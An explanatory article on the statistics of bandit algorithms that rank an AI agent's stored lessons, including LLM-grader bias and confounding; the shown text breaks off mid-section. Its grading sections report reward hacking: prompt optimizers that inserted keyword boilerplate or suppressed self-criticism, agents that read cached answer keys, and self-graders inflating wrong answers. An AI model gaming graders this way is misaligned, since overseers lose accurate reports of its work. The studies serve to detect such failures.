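# Statistical pitfalls of bandit algorithms that tune an agent's own instructions

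## How an agent ranks its own lessons

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. The model reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next action. Its weights usually stay fixed between tasks, so anything it learns in one task is lost unless the agent's software stores it. Many agents therefore keep a library of lessons, which are short written instructions such as "use absolute file paths". The software can insert a lesson into the model's prompt when the lesson seems relevant to a later task.

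A library of lessons soon becomes too large to fit in the prompt, and a lesson that helps with one kind of task can mislead the model in another. Some agents choose among lessons statistically, by giving each session (one run of the agent on a task) a reward between 0 and 1 and using the rewards to decide which lessons to show, rewrite or delete. The mathematics comes mostly from the study of multi-armed bandits. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the name with a gambler at a slot machine that has several levers, or arms, whose payouts she does not know. She has to divide her pulls between the arm that has paid best so far and arms she has hardly tried. For an agent with a library, each lesson is an arm, inserting the lesson is a pull, and the session's reward is the payout.

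The slot machine analogy is weakest in explaining why a session failed. A slot machine's payout depends on the lever the gambler pulled, but a coding session can fail because the task was hard, a server was down, or another lesson gave bad advice. An algorithm that ignores those causes will still score each lesson to two decimal places, but the resulting ranking can be wrong.

### From a written lesson to a score

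Bob, an autonomous agent that runs on the open-source agent program gptme, has described its loop in some detail. Its posts are a first-hand account of a single system, so they are better evidence of how such a loop works than of how effective such loops are in general.

The loop starts with Bob's lessons, which are files in a git repository, a store that keeps every version of every file. *Bob's Knowledge System* (2025) reported more than 60 lessons in December 2025, and *Auditing My Own Learning System* reported 144 by March 2026. gptme's lesson *Thompson Sampling for Work Category Optimization* shows the format. Its Context part describes the situation, its Detection part lists signs that the lesson applies, such as the agent picking its type of work at random or by gut feeling, and its Pattern part supplies code to copy.

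During a session, software compares the conversation with each lesson's keywords. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management*, an article about the same agent, reports that 10 to 15 lessons match in a typical session, from a library of more than 130. The software ranks the matching lessons and inserts as many of the top ones as fit into the prompt. An inserted lesson is said to have "fired".

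A lesson that never triggers gets no score, which can happen because no relevant situation came up or because its keywords failed to match one that did. Bob (2026), in *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct*, checked 147 active lessons against 14 days of transcripts, using the same matching rules as the live system, and found that 86 had triggered. Of the other 61, 50 had no relevant situation in the transcripts, 5 were special cases, and only 6 needed new keywords because theirs had missed relevant situations.

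After the session, a grader produces the reward. In *Thompson Sampling for Agent Learning* (2026), Bob's post from early March, the grader was a script that checked whether the session had produced useful work, such as committed code or a finished task, and recorded yes or no. By April the grades covered productivity, alignment and harm, and lessons gained or lost credit in proportion to the grade. In both versions, every lesson that fired receives the full reward.

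The last step uses the accumulated scores to promote lessons with a strong record and archive those that persistently underperform. Both changes are reversible because the file stays in the repository and only its status changes. Bob's log in April 2026 held 12 such events. The most recent batch contained only promotions, and no lesson met the criteria for automatic archiving.

A hypothetical agent runs 50 sessions a day and holds 150 lessons, each of which fires in 5% of sessions. An average of 7.5 lessons fire per session, and each lesson fires 2.5 times a day, or 75 times in a 30-day month. The agent's rewards average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

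### The Beta update and the random draw

Bob ranks its lessons with Thompson sampling, an algorithm proposed in 1933 for clinical trials of two treatments. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a posterior, which is the probability distribution of the arm's unknown success rate θ given the data so far. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α+β), and it narrows as α+β grows. A new lesson starts at Beta(1, 1), a flat distribution in which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

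With a binary reward the update is a matter of counting. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. Russo and colleagues write both cases as one rule, in which r is the reward:

(α, β) ← (α + r, β + 1 − r)

The rule also accepts fractional rewards, so a reward of 0.8 adds 0.8 to α and 0.2 to β. However, the Beta posterior is exact only for binary rewards. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) therefore converts each fractional reward to a binary one. After a reward of 0.8, its algorithm records a success with probability 0.8 and a failure otherwise. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents the general algorithm in that form. Bob's proportional update omits this random step and adds the same amounts on average, with less noise.

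Suppose a new lesson fires in three sessions with rewards 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows the fractional update beside a binary update that counts any reward of 0.5 or more as a success.

| After session | Reward | Fractional update | Mean | Binary update | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | Beta(1.8, 1.2) | 0.60 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 |
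| 2 | 0.3 | Beta(2.1, 1.9) | 0.53 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Beta(2.8, 2.2) | 0.56 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 |

The first fractional step gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, with mean 1.8/3.0 = 0.60, and the other two steps work the same way. After three sessions the fractional posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.20, so true averages of 0.4 and 0.7 are both still quite plausible.

The Beta formula treats fractional rewards as if they were as noisy as coin flips, which have a standard deviation of 0.50 at a mean of 0.50. The invented agent's rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.25, so its posteriors are about twice as wide as the data warrant. As a result, the algorithm experiments for longer than it needs to, which is a mild fault.

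To rank the matching lessons, the algorithm doesn't compare their averages. It draws one random number from each lesson's posterior, sorts the lessons by these numbers, and takes the top of the list. Russo and colleagues show the benefit with three arms. The first has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, the second has 400 in 1,000, and the third has 2 in 5. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the highest mean, would keep choosing the first arm more or less indefinitely. Thompson sampling picks the first with probability 0.82 and the third with probability 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each is the best arm, given the data. It still tries the third because five tries leave its success rate uncertain. It practically never picks the second, because 1,000 tries have shown that it is almost certainly worse than the first.

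Some systems keep Beta posteriors but do not sample from them when ranking lessons. The code in *Thompson Sampling for Agent Learning* defines a sampling function, but the step that re-ranks matched lessons adds a weighted posterior mean to the keyword score, which makes the selection greedy. A lesson with no entry in the table of means gets a bonus of 0, while an average lesson gets half the weight, so the code puts new lessons at a disadvantage. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management* describes a random draw for the same agent. Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents*, keep Beta posteriors over stored procedures and rank them by expected utility, which is relevance times success rate, minus a penalty for likely failure, plus a bonus that is larger for uncertain procedures. This bonus replaces the random draw as the source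 of exploration.

The arms can instead be actions that a controller takes to manage an agent's memory, as in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (November 2026). The expected reward of each action depends on a list of numbers describing the current situation. The controller still draws at random from a posterior and takes the action with the highest score.

### What the posterior measures

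After a lesson has fired n times, with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the mean of its posterior is

(1 + r₁ + … + rₙ) / (n + 2)

As n grows, the prior's 1 and 2 stop mattering, and the expression becomes the average reward of the sessions in which the lesson fired. It doesn't account for sessions without the lesson, or for what the same sessions would have earned without it. This does no harm in a slot-machine problem, because the arm is the whole cause of the payout. But in an agent, the posterior of a lesson with no effect settles near 0.50 if the lesson fires in ordinary sessions, and somewhere else if it fires in unusual ones. When a session with eight lessons in its prompt earns 0.8, all eight posteriors receive the same 0.8 and 0.2, even if the model ignored one of the lessons.

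The invented library includes a lesson about formatting commit messages and another about recovering from a failed deployment. The commit lesson is triggered in easy sessions, which average 0.60 with or without it. The deployment lesson is triggered in hard sessions and raises their average from 0.40 to 0.45.

| | Formatting lesson | Recovery lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of its sessions, had it been absent | 0.60 | 0.40 |
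| True effect | 0 | +0.05 |
| Where the posterior mean settles | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Mean where it fired minus mean where it did not | about +0.11 | about −0.05 |

The algorithm's posteriors place the useless lesson far above the useful one. More data makes this worse in a sense, because both posteriors narrow and the algorithm assigns a higher probability to that order.

### Two procedures called leave-one-out

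The last row of the table shows a with-without comparison. A lesson's lift is the average reward in logged sessions where it fired minus the average in those where it did not. Practitioners often call this procedure leave-one-out, but it only sorts past sessions and doesn't remove the lesson from any of them. Unlike the posterior, it gives a useless lesson a score near zero when that lesson fires in ordinary sessions. But it compares different tasks, so both of its signs in the table are misleading.

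An ablation, or strict leave-one-out test, reruns the same task with only one lesson removed and compares the two rewards. Averaged over enough runs, the measured effect on reward would be 0 for the formatting lesson and +0.05 for the recovery lesson.

Bob's posts use "leave-one-out" in both senses. *Anatomy of an Autonomous Agent's Learning Pipeline* explains it as asking whether "removing a specific lesson" changed the outcome, and adds that no analysis code was yet running on the data. The analysis Bob described in April instead compares sessions with and without a given lesson. It covered 2,058 sessions with an average reward of 0.501, and 144 lessons had enough data to score. It also compares monitoring sessions with other monitoring sessions, and coding sessions with other coding sessions. That narrows the problem, but tasks within a category still differ in difficulty.

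The bandit's published update rule changes a lesson's numbers only when the lesson fires, so it does not track whether sessions with the lesson score higher than sessions without it. *Closing the Loop* (Bob, 2026) nevertheless describes the bandit as making this comparison.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a paper on checking lessons before an agent stores them, reports an ablation on retail tasks in which the agent's normal search returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. The researchers ran the tasks with the lesson kept, removed without replacement, and corrected. With the wrong lesson in the prompt, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. With the corrected lesson, those figures were 20% and 65%, and correction also did better than removal. The researchers picked cases with a known trap, so the size of the effect tells us about bad lessons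 but little about ordinary ones. The causal claim is still strong because they ran the same tasks under each condition.

Agents in daily use rely on the log instead because ablation takes too many extra runs. To ablate every lesson that fires, the invented agent would need 7.5 extra runs per session, or 375 a day on top of its 50 regular runs. Many real tasks are also hard to repeat. For example, an agent cannot send a customer two versions of the same email to see which one the customer prefers.

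### Published relatives of the loop

*Experience-Guided Behavior Adaptation for Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) comes close to Bob's design. Its method distils short pieces of guidance from an agent's past failures, keeps a Beta posterior over the effectiveness of each piece, and chooses among them by Thompson sampling. It treats the choice as a contextual bandit, in which the best arm may depend on the situation. According to the paper, the method's best results across benchmarks were correcting 69.5% of prior errors and raising accuracy by 26%. A language model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so some prior errors would disappear on a second try without guidance, and the guidance should not get full credit for the 69.5%. Guidance distilled from Qwen3 4B, a small model, also helped the larger Haiku 4.5.

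*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit differently. Its system presents its library as a playbook of separate bullets. One model role, the Generator, attempts the task and marks which bullets were useful and which misled it. A second role, the Reflector, draws lessons from the record, and a third, the Curator, turns them into small edits. Each bullet has two counters, which track how often it was marked helpful and how often harmful.

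The two counters resemble α and β, but they are updated differently. A Beta update credits every lesson that fired with the result of the whole session, whereas a helpful mark goes to one bullet because the model judged that it mattered. The model can therefore rate eight bullets in one prompt separately, and a bullet that helped with a hard task need not be penalized for the task's difficulty. However, these ratings depend on a model's explanation of its own success, which may be wrong in ways that averaging won't correct.

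The system as a whole performs well where feedback is reliable. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email, Zhang and colleagues raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 with correct answers available during learning, and to 57.2 without them. On FiNER, a task of labelling financial documents, learning on the fly without correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3. The main ablations on AppWorld removed the Reflector, the repeated passes over the training tasks and the warm-up phase, so they do not show how much the counters contributed. The work appeared at ICLR 2026, another leading conference. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which also lets the agent revise its methods for curating the playbook, reports higher training accuracy with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

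### What the guarantees assume

Thompson sampling is appealing partly because it has a solid theory. Performance is usually measured by regret, the total reward lost by not playing the best arm every time. Agrawal and Goyal proved that expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps T. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, the bound is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a bound of order √(NT ln T) for N arms, which holds regardless of the gaps between their mean rewards.

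These results hold only under certain assumptions. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) note in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that the achievable guarantees depend on how rewards are assumed to arise. Agrawal and Goyal assume that the algorithm plays one arm at each step and that the reward comes from that arm alone. But the invented agent plays an average of 7.5 lessons at a time and receives a single reward for all of them. When every matching lesson fits into the prompt, the agent uses them all, and the random draw has no effect on the selection.

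The proofs also assume that each arm's reward distribution stays fixed. A lesson's usefulness can change when a new model replaces the old one, or when somebody rewrites the lesson without resetting its score. The theorems cover only the reward that the algorithm receives. The regret bound still holds if a grader overrates long reports, but Thompson sampling will then find the lessons that produce long reports.

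The two-arm proof's argument applies only after the worse arm has been played 24(ln T)/Δ² times. With T covering a year of the invented agent's sessions and a gap of 0.05, that is about 94,000 plays, which would take about a century at 2.5 firings a day. The constant is convenient for the proof, and the algorithm does far better in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the scale of one agent's library.

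*Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management* suggests that about 20 sessions are enough to tell helpful lessons from noise, and about 50 for high confidence. In the invented agent, however, a lesson's average reward has a standard error of 0.056 after 20 firings, which is larger than an effect of 0.05. After 50 firings the error is still 0.035. Reducing it to 0.025, half the size of the effect, takes 100 firings, or 40 days. By then the tasks, the underlying model and the wording of the lesson may all have changed.

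## Grading sessions with a fallible language model

The estimate of 100 firings assumes that the reward reflects how well a session went. Most real tasks have no answer key, so in many agents a language model reads the session's record afterwards and sets the reward. This grader makes mistakes, and some kinds distort a ranking of lessons far more than others.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model's score as a sum:

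score = true reward + bias + noise

For a library of lessons, it helps to divide the bias further, because part of it may be the same in every session and part may depend on which lessons fired.

### Noise, constant bias and lesson-dependent bias

A noisy grader gives the same session different grades on different tries. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times each for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts disagreed with its majority verdict on the same task. Both models are old, and the paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so a current grader should be more consistent on ordinary sessions.

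Grading noise also averages out over many sessions. The hypothetical agent's rewards have a variance of 0.25², or 0.0625. If grading the same session repeatedly gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, noise accounts for 0.01 of that 0.0625, so a perfectly consistent grader would cut the number of sessions needed by only 16%.

A constant grading bias doesn't affect a comparison between sessions with a lesson and sessions without it. If the grader adds 0.10 to every session's score, both averages rise by 0.10, and the lift, which is the difference between them, stays the same. The bias does affect rules with fixed thresholds, such as one that archives lessons averaging below 0.45, and it may not stay constant when somebody changes the grader.

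Graders can give the same answers very different scores. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another's answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 8.02 when Qwen graded them and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Adding questions does not shrink such a gap. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the graders evenly, which cancels the differences between them but leaves any bias they share.

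Grader bias that varies with the lesson directly distorts the estimated lift. Low noise doesn't prevent this, because a grader can make the same mistake every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (test-retest reliability 0.992), yet it was among the graders whose verdicts depended most on an answer's position on the page.

### What a binary grade does to a lift

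Suppose the grader only passes or fails each session. Let θ be the true share of sessions that succeed. The grader's sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it passes a successful session, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it fails an unsuccessful one. The pass rate p includes correct passes and mistaken ones:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If q₁ and q₀ are the same with and without a lesson, the last term cancels when one pass rate is subtracted from the other:

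observed difference = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true difference

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls this multiplier J, after the statistician W. J. Youden. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad sessions equally often.

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.60. A lesson that raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the pass rate from 0.55 to 0.58, so an effect of 0.05 appears as 0.03. Every lesson's effect shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But the grades are about as variable as before, so the data needed grow by a factor of 1/J², or about 2.8. Reducing the standard error of a lesson's pass rate to half the visible effect takes 400 firings with perfect binary grades and 1,100 with this grader. At 2.5 firings a day, that is 160 days with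 perfect grades and 440 with this grader.

### Lessons that make work look better

The order survives only if the grader's error rates are the same with and without the lesson. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula:

observed difference = true difference + (bias with the lesson − bias without it)

The bias in each group is (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) − (1 − q₁)θ, the share of sessions wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed.

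The invented agent might have three lessons, each firing in sessions that would succeed half the time without it. The first tells the agent to run the tests, which makes success more likely. The other two don't affect success, but they change how convincing failed work looks. One tells the agent to finish with a confident summary, which makes failed work more convincing, and the other tells it to list known flaws, which makes failed work less convincing.

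| Lesson | True effect | Wrongly passed failures, without → with | Pass rate, without → with | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | +0.05 | 25% → 25% | 0.55 → 0.58 | +0.03 |
| Confident summary | 0 | 25% → 35% | 0.55 → 0.60 | +0.05 |
| List known flaws | 0 | 25% → 15% | 0.55 → 0.50 | −0.05 |

More sessions would only bring the estimates closer to the figures in the last column. The agent would become more certain that the summary is worth more than the tests, and it might archive the lesson that makes its reports candid.

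Crayton measured an error of this kind. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then faced follow-up prompts that pressured them in different ways. An automatic pipeline that combined fixed rules with a language model flagged the answers that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

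On 300 matched cases, the pipeline measured a 9.3-percentage-point increase in unsupported claims from a neutral prompt to one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. A reference model's labels showed an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference model was also fallible, and the samples were too small to establish that the false-positive rates differed. The 7-point overstatement on matched cases is better supported, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. A grader with good overall accuracy could misjudge a lesson in the same way, because a lesson also changes the prompt.

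A loop that promotes whatever scores well can find such lessons without anybody intending it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that rewrote a contract-review agent's prompt to raise its grades. The grader gave higher grades to explanations containing certain keywords, so the software added an instruction to open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

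In an experiment reported in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list reasons why its links might be invalid. An optimizer rewrote the model's instructions to get higher grades from a grader that read the whole reply. The new instructions discouraged self-criticism, and the grades rose while a stricter measure of quality fell. The researchers had told the optimizer to look for exploits, so the result does not show how often an optimizer would find one without being told to look.

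### Inflated grades in a store of past episodes

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that grade their own work and learn from the grades. These agents store whole episodes, each with a task, an answer and a score, and retrieve them as precedents for new tasks. The researchers used the correct answers only afterwards, to measure how far off the scores were.

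On factual questions, the agents often marked their own wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 for 41% and GPT-5.4-mini for 54%. These figures don't support ranking the models, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for each one.

An inflated score can make an agent more likely to retrieve a wrong episode, or to trust it once retrieved. When scores affect retrieval, the agent picks episodes with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score and T controls how much scores matter. Raising a wrong episode's score from 0 to b then multiplies its chance of retrieval by up to e^(b/T), which is about 7.4 for b = 0.5 and T = 0.25. An agent that retrieves by similarity alone avoids this problem, but if the score appears beside the episode, the agent may still copy a wrong answer because it earlier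 gave that answer a high grade.

Regrading the store with a stronger model achieved little. In the store that Asadolahi and colleagues used for this test, the correlation between scores and truth began at 0.22. It rose to 0.32 with regrading by GPT-5.4, to 0.27 with the average of three models of the GPT-5.4 family, and to 0.81 with a checker that looked up outside evidence.

The reason lies in how the graders' errors are related. Let b be the first grader's error on an episode, and write the second grader's error as βb + η, where η is unrelated to b. Moving the stored score a fraction α of the way towards the second grade leaves an error of

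(1 − α(1 − β))b + αη

The second grade dilutes the old error when β is 0, but when β is 1, all of the old error remains and η adds to it. At β = 0.5, half of the old error remains even if the second grade replaces the first entirely. The paper calls independent errors a necessary condition for correction, which is somewhat too strong, since the formula allows a small improvement whenever β is below 1. The test was also severe, because only 15 of the 144 episodes that the agent had marked correct were actually correct. Shared blind spots may matter less on tasks that models usually get right.

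The researchers then tried a full agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. They ran the questions in two orders.

| Agent | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with the agent's own grades | 54.0% |
| Memory with suspicious episodes marked down | 56.9% |

The correction marked an episode down if the query crashed, timed out, gave different results on two runs, returned nothing where the question expected an answer, or filtered on a name that was not in the question. These checks required neither the right answers nor another model. About 90% of the marked episodes were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes, although the checks missed many wrong ones. The correction improved on self-graded memory by 1.9 points in one order and 3.9 in the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Self-graded memory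 still beat no memory, so inflated grades reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it.

Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that the errors compound. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the episodes it retrieved were wrong answers marked as correct, and on 61% when all of them were. From these rates, they predict that 45% of the episodes marked correct will eventually be wrong. The actual share was 42%, while a calculation that ignores this feedback gives 28%.

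This match is weaker evidence for compounding than it looks. The 28% figure assumes an agent that fails on 32% of questions, but the agent without memory failed on 47.6%. The self-grader passed 90% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones. At those rates, if an agent fails on 46% of questions for any reason, 42% of the episodes it marks correct will be wrong.

### From stored episodes to lessons

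Only part of this applies to lessons. A lesson's score averages many sessions, and a grader that is lenient towards failure in general is lenient with or without the lesson, so its leniency shrinks the measured lift rather than inflating it.

The BIRD self-grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 but a specificity of only 0.24, so J is 0.14. A lesson that raises the true success rate by 0.05 would appear to raise it by only 0.007, and measuring that effect would take about 50 times as many sessions as with perfect grades. Suppose half of all sessions fail, and a lesson about presentation raises the share of failed sessions that the grader passes from 76% to 80%. That lesson would show a false gain of 0.02, nearly three times the apparent gain from the useful lesson.

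The retrieval channel applies to lessons only if they compete for space in the prompt and the agent ranks them by score. The trust channel applies only if the agent shows the model those scores. An agent that mistakes a failed session for a success may also write its error down as general advice, which is a route specific to lessons. The experiments on stored episodes did not measure how often that happens.

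### Saturated rewards and missing grades

Rewards can mislead even when no language model assigns them. Bob, the agent from the previous section, also uses Thompson sampling to choose what kind of work to do, such as coding or triage. At first, a session earned 1 if it produced anything and 0 otherwise. *When Your Bandit Stops Exploring* (Bob, 2026) reports that about 85% of sessions earned a 1. Five of the six categories had a β of about 1.0, the starting value, which means they had almost no recorded failures. Their means lay between 0.89 and 0.97.

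This reward was saturated because adequate sessions already earned the maximum, so a lesson or category that made them excellent could not raise it. Saturation does not explain the whole pattern, though. Triage had about 36 recorded successes, and at a success rate of 85% it should also have had about six failures. The loop was probably losing failures before they reached the counters.

Bob replaced the binary reward with a graded one. A session with one deliverable earns 0.5, one with two or three earns 0.7, and one with four or more earns at least 0.9. The script then subtracts up to 0.25 for blockers and smaller amounts for signs of trouble in the session's journal. A replay of 737 past sessions produced 25 distinct rewards and category means between 0.33 and 0.53.

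The new reward carries more information, but lessons can influence it without improving the work. For example, a lesson about splitting work into smaller commits could raise the count of deliverables, and one about recording mistakes in the journal could lower the reward by 0.10 in each session where the agent follows it. The replay also revealed a bug that had left the deliverables field empty in every stored record, so the live system had been giving every productive session 0.3.

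Later in March 2026, Bob found that missing grades had been entering the loop as bad ones. A language model graded each session, and if the model failed, a script graded the record of the agent's tool calls. If the script found nothing, the session received a floor score of 0.1. *When Your Reinforcement Signal Lies* (Bob, 2026) traces two sessions that had each submitted a real code contribution. Another process had overwritten the path to their logs, the quota for calls to the grading model had run out, and the record of tool calls was an empty stub, so both sessions scored 0.1. The monitoring raised no alarm because it checked what share of sessions had a grade, and 0.1 counted as a grade.

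If a share m of a lesson's sessions receives a floor f instead of their usual average μ, the lesson's average falls by m(μ − f). In the invented agent, losing 10% of grades to a floor of 0.1 lowers a lesson's average by 0.04, almost as much as a useful lesson raises it. If every lesson loses grades at the same rate, most of this bias cancels in the lift. But the missing tool-call records came from sessions in separate working copies of the code, so a lesson that fires mainly in such sessions would look harmful.

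Replacing unreadable ratings with a middle value is also unsafe. Wahi describes an optimizer that deleted the scoring rules from the prompt of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. Software could no longer read the ratings, so it replaced each with a 3. Because 3 was close to the typical reference rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer promoted the broken prompt.

It is safer to leave a lesson's posterior unchanged when a grade is missing, count the missing grades for each lesson, and regrade those sessions later if their records still exist. Skipping them permanently also causes bias if bad sessions lose their grades more often, for instance because they crash. Bob instead chose to fall back on keywords in the journal, which would have given the two sessions about 0.32. He also added an alert for sessions that contain commits but score 0.1.

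### Checks, blinding and repeated grading

Execution checks are attractive because their errors have different causes from a language model's. For example, a confident summary doesn't change a test result. But these checks usually catch only some failures, as on BIRD, and lessons can affect them too. A lesson that tells the agent to suppress error messages will reduce crashes without fixing anything. The agent must also have no access to the answers. Wahi found agents that read cached answer keys and scored 100% on a test suite, compared with 68.1% for the same agent without file access.

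Blinding means hiding from the grader whatever should not affect the grade. Removing the lessons from the session's record prevents the grader from rewarding an agent merely for obeying them. The grader can still infer the lessons from the agent's style, so it helps to remove the agent's commentary too and grade only the finished work. For part of their stricter measure, Biddulph and Carroll used a grader that saw only the word chain. They scored the self-criticism separately because the user had asked for it. When the agent's report is itself the product, as in research or customer support, little can be hidden from the grader.

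Some systems have the model rate its inputs instead. DiRocco (2026), in *Gradient-Free Retrieval Weight Learning via Thompson Sampling with LLM Self-Assessment*, used such ratings to tune how an agent retrieves memories and reported no drift in the ratings over 2,200 episodes. Stable ratings can still be wrong, and a lesson the model rates as useful may not improve the result.

Repeated grading reduces only noise. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 verdicts was enough to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability on average. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) states that agreement across repeated samples measures the randomness of the model's output, but that finding the direction of its errors requires trusted labels.

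Grading with several different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

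Changing the grader's output format may help more than rewriting its criteria. Wahi revised the code-rating model's criteria four times without progress, then required it to give its reasons before its score. Exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the model matched the reference on just five more of the 54 repositories, or three more than with the original prompt, and a model had produced most of the reference ratings.

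### Correcting the estimate with human grades

People can grade a random subsample of sessions and so measure the grader's errors directly. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening, solves the pass-rate equation for the true success rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Correcting a pass rate of 0.58 for the error rates above gives (0.58 + 0.75 − 1)/0.60 = 0.55, the true value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for model graders, with a confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it. The study measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, and assumed that both held for all 65,704 pairs.

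That assumption is the weak point for lessons. Using the same error rates for every lesson divides every observed difference by the same J, so the order doesn't change and the confident summary's false difference of 0.05 grows to 0.083. A grader that misses most failures creates another problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a live transaction agent, and concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true rate. This matters especially for harm scores.

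Fiedler shows that using shared error rates can badly mislead a comparison. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. A correction that used the same error rates for both put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

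Prediction-powered inference copes better with a poor grader. It starts from the human grades and uses the model's grades only to refine them:

estimate = human mean + λ × (grader's mean on all sessions − grader's mean on the human-graded ones)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human grades. In Fiedler's biology example, this method got the sign of the difference right but estimated its size at about 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excluded the true value. To evaluate a lesson, the calculation has to be done separately for sessions with and without it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the need for trusted labels by more than half if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades.

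Human grading for a whole library therefore takes a lot of work. Crayton had 48 checked answers per prompt, and the corrected effect of one prompt still had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. In the invented agent, where each session covers 7.5 lessons on average, checking 48 firings for each of 150 lessons would require at least 960 sessions, or 19 days of work. Intervals as wide as Crayton's could not distinguish a lesson worth 0.05 from a harmful one.

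It makes more sense to reserve human grades for a few lessons, such as those that are close to promotion and tell the agent how to present its work. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) studies a bandit version of this trade-off, in which the algorithm can use a cheap grader with a persistent bias for each arm or pay for a reliable verifier.

Reading the lessons takes even less work, since a person can read a library of 150 short instructions in perhaps an hour. When Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the instructions that exploited the grader from their optimized prompts, the grades fell and true quality rose, but they had told the model which exploit to look for. A reader without that hint will recognize an instruction to hide flaws but could easily miss a harmless-looking line about confident summaries.

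## Lessons that fire in hard tasks look harmful

The with-without comparison would be unreliable even if the grades were perfect. The invented lesson about failed deployments was useful, but it had a negative lift because it fired in hard sessions. This is confounding, in which a common cause (here the type of task) affects both whether the lesson fires and how high the reward is.

Suppose half of the invented agent's sessions are repairs and half are building work. Without a certain lesson, repairs average 0.35 and building sessions 0.60. The lesson adds 0.03 to either kind, and it fires in 80% of repairs and 10% of building sessions. In 1,000 sessions, the log would look like this:

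| | Sessions with the lesson | Mean reward | Sessions without it | Mean reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 400 | 0.380 | 100 | 0.350 | +0.03 |
| Building | 50 | 0.630 | 450 | 0.600 | +0.03 |
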